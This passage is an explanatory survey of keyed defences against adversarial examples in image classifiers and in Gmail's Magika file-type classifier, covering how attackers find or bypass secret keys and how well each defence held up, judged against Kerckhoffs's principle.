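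*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) proposed a scheme with far more keys, but the network can cancel every one of them. The scheme starts from a public ImageNet network whose first layer divides the picture into 7-by-7-pixel blocks and computes weighted sums of the 147 values in each block. The key shuffles those values, so there are 147!, or about $10^{256}$, possible keys. The defender then retrains only the first and last layers.

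Suppose the first layer computes $2a+5b$ from two values $a$ and $b$. If the key swaps the values, swapping the weights restores the same sum. In general, if $E$ contains the weights, $P$ is the shuffle and $v$ is the list of values in a block, then

$$E\,v = (E P^{-1})(P v)$$

A first layer with the weights $EP^{-1}$ would turn the keyed classifier back into the public network, which had 0% robust accuracy. The retrained layer evidently did not reach this solution, since clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 72.0% and the classifier kept 64.7% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the public network at 4/255. But the protection came from the difference between the new weights and the old ones, which the number of possible shuffles does not measure.

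A defence can also have a huge number of possible keys that the attacker doesn't need to search. In *Blind Pre-Processing* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2018), the defender hides the function that prepares each picture inside a circuit whose layout looks the same whatever it computes. Rakin and colleagues estimate that the circuit has about $9 \times 10^{77}$ possible keys. Hiding the function goes against Kerckhoffs's principle, because the function is part of the design. Rakin and colleagues also assume the attacker has the training pictures from before and after this step. The attacker could use those pairs to train another network to imitate the function, without unlocking the circuit.

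### Finding the key or doing without it

AprilPyone and Kiya also tested an attacker who improves a guess step by step. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the classifier becomes more accurate on 128 labelled pictures. A 4 by 4 block has 48 values and therefore 1,128 pairs to try. The search went through these pairs up to ten times, for at most 11,280 trials. For the method that inverts values, the search found a key with which PGD succeeded on 77.8% of pictures, although there are $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible keys.

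The search works because a partly correct key makes the classifier more accurate, much as a few correct letters help a codebreaker solve a simple substitution cipher. It failed against shuffling and enciphering, where attack success stayed below 4%. AprilPyone and Kiya point out that the search requires the weights, but their white-box attacker has them.

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way to avoid looking for the key. The attacker keeps the published classifier $f$ fixed and trains a new function $h_\psi$ to take the place of the secret transformation:

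$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(f(h_\psi(x)),y)\big]$$

The new function only has to turn ordinary pictures into something that $f$ classifies correctly, so it doesn't have to reproduce the transformation. The attacker then runs PGD through $h_\psi$ and $f$ together and submits the resulting image to the real system. Rusu and colleagues report that this attack invalidated the block-shuffling defence.

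A keyed classifier learns its weights from pictures transformed with one particular key, so its published weights contain information about that key, which an attacker can exploit. A cipher's public design contains no such information, because it is finished before anyone chooses a key.

Rusu and colleagues proposed a more complicated transformation. For each picture, the defender trains a small network to predict each pixel's colour from its position, then gives the classifier the activity of that network's middle layer instead of the colours. The key is the 64-bit random seed for this training. The scheme hindered the new attack too, although that attack did better than the others they tried. They did not claim that the classifier was robust.

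### Training under other keys

An attacker can also create adversarial examples on a separate network. When AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker train that network with a different key, 1.5% to 6.4% of the examples fooled the target classifier. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022) tried more kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows the success rates against a classifier that shuffles 4 by 4 blocks.

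| Attack | Made on an ordinary network | Made under another key | Made on the keyed classifier with its own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with automatic step size | 99.3% | 25.8% | 100% |
| The same, aimed at chosen wrong classes | 78.2% | 15.3% | 100% |
| Smallest-change attack | 1.4% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Square Attack | 15.2% | 15.8% | 100% |

The best attack without the target classifier used no key. But this test was unusually easy for the attacker because Tanaka and colleagues had enlarged the pictures from 32 to 224 pixels across. Each original pixel then covered about 7 by 7 pixels, so shuffling 4 by 4 blocks changed little except the colours. With 16 by 16 blocks, success in the first column's best case fell to 56.0%, and to 24.4% if the key enciphered the values instead of shuffling them. The choice of attack mattered as much as the key, since a tester who used only the smallest-change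 attack would have thought the classifier almost invulnerable.

MaungMaung and colleagues, who include both inventors of the block-wise defence, tested it again on ImageNet, using AutoAttack at 4/255. Its accuracy was 75.7% on clean pictures and 67.0% on adversarial pictures made against an ordinary network. Under the defence's original threat model, in which the attacker has the weights, an attack with a guessed key reduced accuracy to 10.1%. In the original test, PGD had succeeded on at most 7% of ImageNet pictures, even with twice the perturbation budget.

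Their newer scheme keeps the retrained layers secret as well as the key, so it resembles a classifier with partly secret weights. One version has five keys, each with its own first and last layers, and picks a key at random for each picture. MaungMaung and colleagues let the attacker train layers under other keys and average the gradient over them. The attack's success rate rose from 8.5% with one key to 10.9% with three and 14.8% with five, the most they tested. More keys might have raised it further. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) also combines models with different keys, relying on Tanaka and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer poorly between such models.

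### What queries give away

Taran and colleagues warn that an attacker who sees the scrambled picture can easily find the key. Two queries would be enough, because the attacker can give each of the 784 pixels its own pair of grey values, one in each picture, and see where every pair ends up. Hiding the scrambled picture prevents this, but the attacker they consider still receives a label for every submission. Taran and colleagues did not test an attack that uses those labels to search for adversarial examples.

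AprilPyone and Kiya tested query attacks, but the attacker queried the classifier under a wrong key. They assume that the attacker never sees an answer computed with the correct key. But if the provider holds the key and applies it to every submitted picture, anyone who can read the classifier's output sees such answers. Cryptographers assume the opposite, that the attacker can obtain encryptions under the correct key.

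Tanaka and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on every picture when it could query the keyed classifier with the right key in place. The attacker does not need to learn the key, because the classifier's scores alone are enough to guide the search.

AprilPyone and Kiya also describe a service that requires users to supply the key with each picture. An attacker could carry out the step-by-step search without the weights by submitting guessed keys. At 128 pictures per trial, the search would take about 1.4 million queries. Shumailov and colleagues also expect attackers to try many inputs to work out the hidden rule, and they propose changing the key in response.

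### Replacing a key

Changing the key usually means retraining the classifier, because its weights have adapted to the old key. Taran and colleagues suggest giving each self-driving car its own key and classifier, which would limit the damage from one leak but require separate training for every car. A manufacturer using Shumailov and colleagues' hidden rules could sell one version to the public and another to industry. The researchers expect adversarial examples made for one version to fail on the other, but they did not test this.

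AprilPyone and Kiya trained their ImageNet classifier for 15 passes through 1.28 million pictures. MaungMaung and colleagues reduced this to a single pass for two layers. In their scheme, the defender could change keys instantly by rearranging the first layer's weights to match the new key, but the classifier would then treat every picture as before, so old adversarial examples would still work. A new key helps only if it changes which pictures fool the classifier, and so far that has required new training.

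### Rounding to secret primes

One recent detector avoids most of this retraining. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) convert each pixel value to a whole number and round it to a neighbouring prime. A secret bit for each position determines whether the value is rounded down or up. On a scale of 100, for example, 38 becomes 37 if the bit is 0 and 41 if it is 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so there are $2^{3072}$ or about $10^{925}$ keys. To change the key, the defender would have to round the detector's reference pictures again and refit a small classifier, but could leave the main network unchanged.

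The detector finds the reference pictures closest to the submitted one, first by the network's internal representation and then by the rounded pixel values. An adversarial example moves towards the wrong class in the internal representation, but its rounded pixel values change much less, so the two sets of neighbours should no longer match. The detector was at least 95% accurate against twelve of the thirteen attacks not designed to evade it, and 85.7% accurate against the other, blurring.

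Kaul and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows everything except the secret bits $b$. The attacker averages over random guesses for them:

$$\max_x\ L(f(x),y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[C(x,x_0;b)\big]$$

The first term rewards a wrong answer. The penalty $C$ measures how far the rounded picture's internal representation and features are from those of the original picture $x_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The detector's accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets of small pictures. If these figures weight clean pictures and adversarial examples equally, and the detector still accepted about 98% of clean pictures, it missed between 18% and 30% of the adversarial examples.

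The attacker in this test knows as much as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but the attack uses that knowledge poorly because its two terms work against each other. The network computes its answer from the same internal representation that the penalty tries to keep unchanged. In a second version of the attack, Kaul and colleagues doubled the weight of this part of the penalty. The detector requires only that the two sets of neighbours match, not that the representation stay unchanged. A better attack would aim for the amount of mismatch found in an ordinary picture, much as the successful attack on the noise detector copied ordinary scores.

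The secret bits may also matter very little. On a scale of 10,000, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so changing a bit moves a pixel value by at most 0.0036 of its full range, less than the smallest step of 1/255 in an ordinary picture. An attacker who guesses every bit at random therefore gets almost the same rounded picture as the defender. The detector also worked about equally well on a scale of 100 million, where the bits have more than a thousand times less effect. However, replacing the primes with evenly spaced values lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%, which is hard to reconcile with the bits having so little effect. One would have to repeat the attack with the bits revealed to find out what the secrecy adds.

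The proof mentioned in the paper's title is about the gap in mismatch between clean and altered pictures. It depends on assumptions about the geometry of the pictures, and the gap it guarantees can be zero. It does not show that finding the secret bits, or evading the detector without them, is computationally hard.

### A proof based on signatures

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved robustness from a cryptographic assumption, for classification tasks that they designed themselves. They used digital signatures, in which the signer has a private key for signing messages and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the private key, no feasible computation can produce a valid signature for a new message.

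The construction starts with any task whose classifier is usually right but easy to fool, and attaches a signature to every example. The new classifier rejects any example whose signature is invalid. An attacker who changes the example itself has to forge a signature for the altered version. Replacing only the signature achieves nothing, because the example and its label stay the same.

The classifier needs the public key to check signatures, but in the standard theory of learning it receives only examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new pair of keys for each example and attach the public one to it. This also lets the attacker create a new pair of keys, sign the altered example, and replace the attached public key.

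An error-correcting code prevents the attacker from replacing the public key. In this task, the attacker can change only a limited number of entries, but by any amount. Suppose the code repeats every bit of the public key 101 times and the classifier takes the majority value of each bit's copies. Changing one bit of the key then requires changing 51 entries, which is too many if the limit is 50. The signature doesn't need this protection because a replacement signature would still have to pass the check with the original public key.

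An attacker with realistic computing power can therefore do almost no better than wait for the original classifier's ordinary mistakes. With unlimited time, the attacker could find an adversarial example for the original classifier and then try possible signatures until one passed. Garg and colleagues also built a two-class task in which the classifier is not allowed to reject any input. The classifier's error rate is close to zero against realistic attackers and close to one half against those with unlimited time. Conversely, they proved that any such gap between the two kinds of attacker implies that computationally hard problems of the sort cryptography needs exist.

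The finished classifier contains no secret, so it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle even if the attacker has all its weights. The private keys belong to whoever creates the examples, and nobody needs them after signing.

Natural pictures, such as a photograph of a stop sign, have no such signer, and someone who uploads an altered photograph controls the file from the start. A trusted camera could sign its pictures, but the signature would only expose later tampering with the file, not a sticker on the sign. Harmless compression or resizing, which people expect an image classifier to tolerate, would also invalidate an ordinary signature. Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness can make classifiers of natural images more robust.

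## Gmail's file-type classifier

By October 2025, Gmail was using a secret key to protect Magika, a classifier that identifies an email attachment's file type from its bytes. Google had published the model and its weights, and Gmail ran the same weights, so anyone could prepare a white-box attack on their own computer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) carried out such an attack, tested six defences and helped Gmail deploy the last of them.

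### Why Gmail identifies file types

Gmail scans attachments for malware. Its more sophisticated scanners each specialise in one type of file, such as PDFs or Windows programs, and running all of them on every attachment would take too much computation. Gmail therefore checks for known malware first, then uses a classifier called Magika to identify the file type and sends the attachment to the matching scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, Gmail may send it to a scanner that cannot recognise PDF malware, and so miss the malware even though every scanner works as designed.

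Older tools identify file types with handwritten rules, while Gmail uses a trained model. Google's *Magika* (2024) announced the model's public release and reported that the model was routing hundreds of billions of files a week in Gmail and other services. The model's better accuracy let Google send 11% more files to specialised scanners for malicious documents.

The first version of Magika that Google released takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and chooses among 113 file types. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, reported about 99% accuracy on more than a million test files. They also warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes that fool it, and that making the model resistant would take significant work. Gmail adopted Magika alongside its older file-type checks because it was more accurate than they were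 on many important types.

### Thirteen bytes

Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the published weights. They sent several files through Gmail and confirmed that it behaved like the public model. They had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to their own accounts.

The researchers measured an attack by how many bytes it changed, and each byte could change by any amount. Their test set contained 1,130 files, ten of each type. When they ignored whether an altered file would still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of the files. They then required the files to remain valid and tested seven common formats, including PDFs and Office documents. Changing thirteen bytes, less than 1% of the 1,536 that Magika reads, fooled it on 90% of these files, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

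These figures are for Magika alone. To test Gmail as a whole, Nasr and colleagues altered a malicious PDF so that it got past Magika and Gmail's other file-type checks, and Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts. This shows that the weakness was real, but not how often an attacker could have exploited it. They checked that the malware still worked in the files used for the demonstration, but did not check this for every format.

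The number of changed bytes is a less meaningful limit than the perturbation budget for a picture, because nobody judges an attachment by looking at its bytes. An attacker who needs to change 1,000 bytes can often do so. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the count mainly to compare how difficult different defences make the attack.

### The defences that Gmail did not adopt

For the defences, Nasr and colleagues let the defender keep a small set of secrets, as ordinary security software does. The attacker knew the architecture and training method and could collect similar training files, but did not have the production weights or the secrets, and so had to rely on adversarial examples transferring from substitute models.

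The simplest defence was to retrain the model from a different random starting point and keep the new weights private. An attacker who used a single substitute and changed ten bytes then succeeded only 35% of the time. But an attacker who trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them did almost as well as one who had the production weights. An attacker could probably train a usable substitute in about a day. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in just under a week on one consumer graphics card, and it was already very accurate after the first few of 30 passes through the data.

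Giving the private model a different architecture also made transfer harder at first. The attacker then trained substitute models with different numbers and sizes of layers, and the attacks succeeded more often again.

The next defence still had the model read 1,536 bytes in three segments, but the defender secretly shifted each segment by up to a few hundred bytes and varied its length. These offsets are the same for every file, so they are a secret key rather than a random draw for each file. Attacks built on a single substitute model trained with other offsets transferred poorly. The success rate rose above 90% when the attack used ensembles of up to 4,096 substitutes, each with random offsets.

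An attacker could also reduce this work by sending test files and using the model's outputs to narrow down the offsets, because the attacker can check parts of the key separately. If each of the three segments could start at any of 500 positions, there would be 125 million combinations, but an attacker who could test one segment at a time would need at most 1,500 trials.

Adversarial training gave too little protection to justify its loss of accuracy. Nasr and colleagues trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. The models resisted attacks within those limits, but attacks that changed more bytes soon succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with the ten-byte limit and below 90% with the fifteen-byte limit. If Gmail's files resembled the test set, a loss of two percentage points on 100 billion files a week would mean two billion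 more mistakes a week.

The fifth defence, similarity unpairing, altered the public model instead. An attack made on the public model transfers well if its gradients point in similar directions to those of the private one. The defender therefore trains the public model further with the loss

$$L\big(f_{\text{pub}}(x),y\big) + \lambda \cdot \cos\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{pub}},\, \nabla_x L_{\text{priv}}\big)$$

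The first term keeps the public model accurate. The second penalises the public model when its gradient points the same way as the private model's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Training with this loss hardly affected accuracy and hindered an attacker who used only the public model. But an attacker who knew about the method could train more models with the same kind of loss, and with enough of them the attack became effective again.

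### One round of AES

The defence that Gmail adopted transforms the 1,536 bytes with a weakened form of AES before the model reads them. The US government standardised this cipher in NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), and its design is public. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. It first combines each 16-byte block with values derived from the key, then applies repeated rounds. Each round replaces every byte according to a fixed table, moves the bytes around within the block, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the result with more values derived from the key. The full cipher has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key's length, but Gmail uses only one.

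The defence divides the input into 96 blocks and transforms each one separately with the same secret key. Google then trains the model on the transformed bytes. The model can learn to recognise them because the transformation never changes, so if the first 16 bytes of two files are identical, the first 16 bytes of their transformed versions are identical too.

Similar files also remain similar after one standard AES round. Suppose the first blocks of two PDFs differ only in one digit of the version number. Each input byte affects only four bytes of the result, so the other twelve are the same in both files. The model can use those twelve as evidence that both files are PDFs.

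After two rounds, the one digit would affect all 16 bytes. Full AES would make the two blocks look unrelated, so a model could recognise only blocks identical to ones it had seen in training. Nasr and colleagues found that a single round had little effect on accuracy, but that accuracy fell significantly as they added more. Accuracy also fell when they used a mode of AES that makes each block depend on the ones before it, so that a difference near the start of a file affects everything after it.

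The key hinders transfer because the same change to a file has different effects under different keys. Changing one byte may turn four transformed bytes into values that the attacker's substitute model associates with another file type. Under Gmail's key, those four bytes take other values, and the production model may respond quite differently. The attacker therefore needs a change that works under nearly every key.

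Gmail's model has to work with only one key, unlike a network with random dropout masks or transformations, so Google can train it for that key. If the model received a new random key for every file, it would have to recognise each file type under any key, which would be much harder to learn.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who trained 512 substitutes with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 bytes changed, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to the search, because changing many bytes at random can also cause misclassification. The attack might succeed more often with more substitutes, and the attack on the secret offsets used up to eight times as many.

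The transformation adds less than a microsecond per file to the original model's running time of about six milliseconds. Gmail deployed the defence before Nasr and colleagues published their results, and they report that their attacks no longer work against the defended classifier.

They suspect the method works because file types differ so much that the differences survive the transformation. The method might reduce accuracy much more on a harder task, such as recognising objects in photographs, but they did not test it on one.

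### What stayed secret

| | When Nasr and colleagues attacked | After Gmail adopted the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training method | Known | Known |
| Defence method | No defence | Published, including the single round |
| Production weights | Public | Secret |
| AES key | No key | Secret |

Gmail's original arrangement had the public design that Kerckhoffs wanted but no key, so its only defence was the model's own robustness. The new arrangement meets his principle if the production weights count as part of the key. The weights do belong with the key, because they only work with the one Google used in training, and replacing either means replacing both.

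If the weights count as part of the design, as they usually do in white-box tests, it is less clear whether the defence satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. Nasr and colleagues did not report a test in which the attacker had the weights but not the AES key. In the image defences, attackers with the weights sometimes recovered the key or trained a substitute for the secret transformation, and the same might be possible here. An attacker with both the weights and the key could attack the model directly.

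A single round of AES is very weak encryption, so the strength of the full cipher offers little reassurance. Even the shortest AES key has $2^{128}$ possible values, but a cryptographer who saw a few blocks before and after the round could recover the key. Gmail's attackers see only what happens to their attachments, so the protection depends on how little they can learn from that.

Nasr and colleagues answered the question about training under other keys more thoroughly than the other questions that apply to any keyed classifier. Replacing the key is also practical, since the retraining it requires takes days on modest hardware and Fratantonio and colleagues say that Google can automate it. The effect of repeated queries is less certain. Anyone can email attachments to their own account and see which ones arrive, and Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker with a large budget could still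 find a way past the defence by searching.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's malware detection. An attacker would then do better to try another method, such as disguising the malware from the specialised scanner. Nasr and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples, which researchers have failed to do in more than a decade.

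This is a reasonable aim for one component among several, but cryptographers expect a good cipher to make the attacker's work impossible in practice. Training 512 substitutes takes a lot of computation but is feasible. At a week each, it would take nearly ten years on one graphics card, or about five weeks on 100. Fewer passes through the data would shorten this considerably.

Nasr and colleagues concede that releasing Magika openly may have made attacks easier, but argue that it also lets security researchers study a real system and develop better defences. They published their defence code but withheld the attack code, which universities can request. In November 2025, a month after the study, Google released a new public version that recognises more than 200 file types (*Announcing Magika 1.0*, 2025).

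The case fits Park and Park's argument that well-meaning people are more likely to find a flaw first when a system is open. But it is weak evidence, because all ten researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind and seven had helped to build Magika, so they could probably have studied the model even if Google had never published it. The release may have mattered more because it gave Google a reason to assume that attackers had the weights.

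### Revealing that a model is defended

Gmail's users now know that its classifier has a defence and how that defence works. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked whether a defender loses anything by revealing only whether a model is defended. They studied image classifiers and attackers who can only transfer adversarial examples from a substitute model.

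They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 181 networks as substitutes and targets. About half were ordinary, and the rest came from a public collection of networks built to resist adversarial examples. The perturbation budgets were the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

On average, attacks were more effective when the substitute matched the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 networks, the best attack from an undefended substitute raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best from a defended one raised it by 17.2. The substitute did not need the same defence as the target, and more robust substitutes did not consistently produce stronger attacks. Earlier tests of transfer attacks had mostly used undefended substitutes, so they made defended networks look safer than they were. This supports the rule that a tester should assume the attacker knows about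 the defence.

Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice of networks as a game. The defender uses a defended or an undefended network, the attacker picks a defended or an undefended substitute, and the attacker's payoff is the share of pictures that the target gets wrong. These are the payoffs for one of the attacks on ImageNet:

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
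|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender reveals which network it uses, its best choice is a defended one. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. If both sides choose in secret, the defender's best strategy is to use an undefended network 21.53% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker uses, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points.

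In this example, the defender has a reason to sometimes use an undefended network because undefended networks make fewer ordinary mistakes. They misclassify 24.2% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, compared with 28.3% for defended networks. If the payoff counted only the errors that the attack adds, the defended network would be the better choice against either substitute, and secrecy would not help the defender.

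Across the nine attacks and two datasets, revealing the choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. A real attacker would choose the best of the nine attacks. Against such an attacker, the defender lost nothing by revealing the choice on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.18 points on ImageNet, or about nine of the 5,000 test pictures.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, and that a defender can benefit from hiding whether a model is defended. They agree that obscurity alone is not enough, and they expect secrecy to help more if a defender can choose among several defences that fail on different pictures.

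However, the measured loss is very small, and it arises because the transparent defender must commit to one type of network and announce it. A defender could instead announce the probabilities, 21.53% and 78.47%, and hide only the choice for each picture. The attacker in the example would still get 36.07%, because neither substitute does better against that mixture. A defender in this game can therefore publish the whole design without losing anything against the kind of opponent Shannon assumed.
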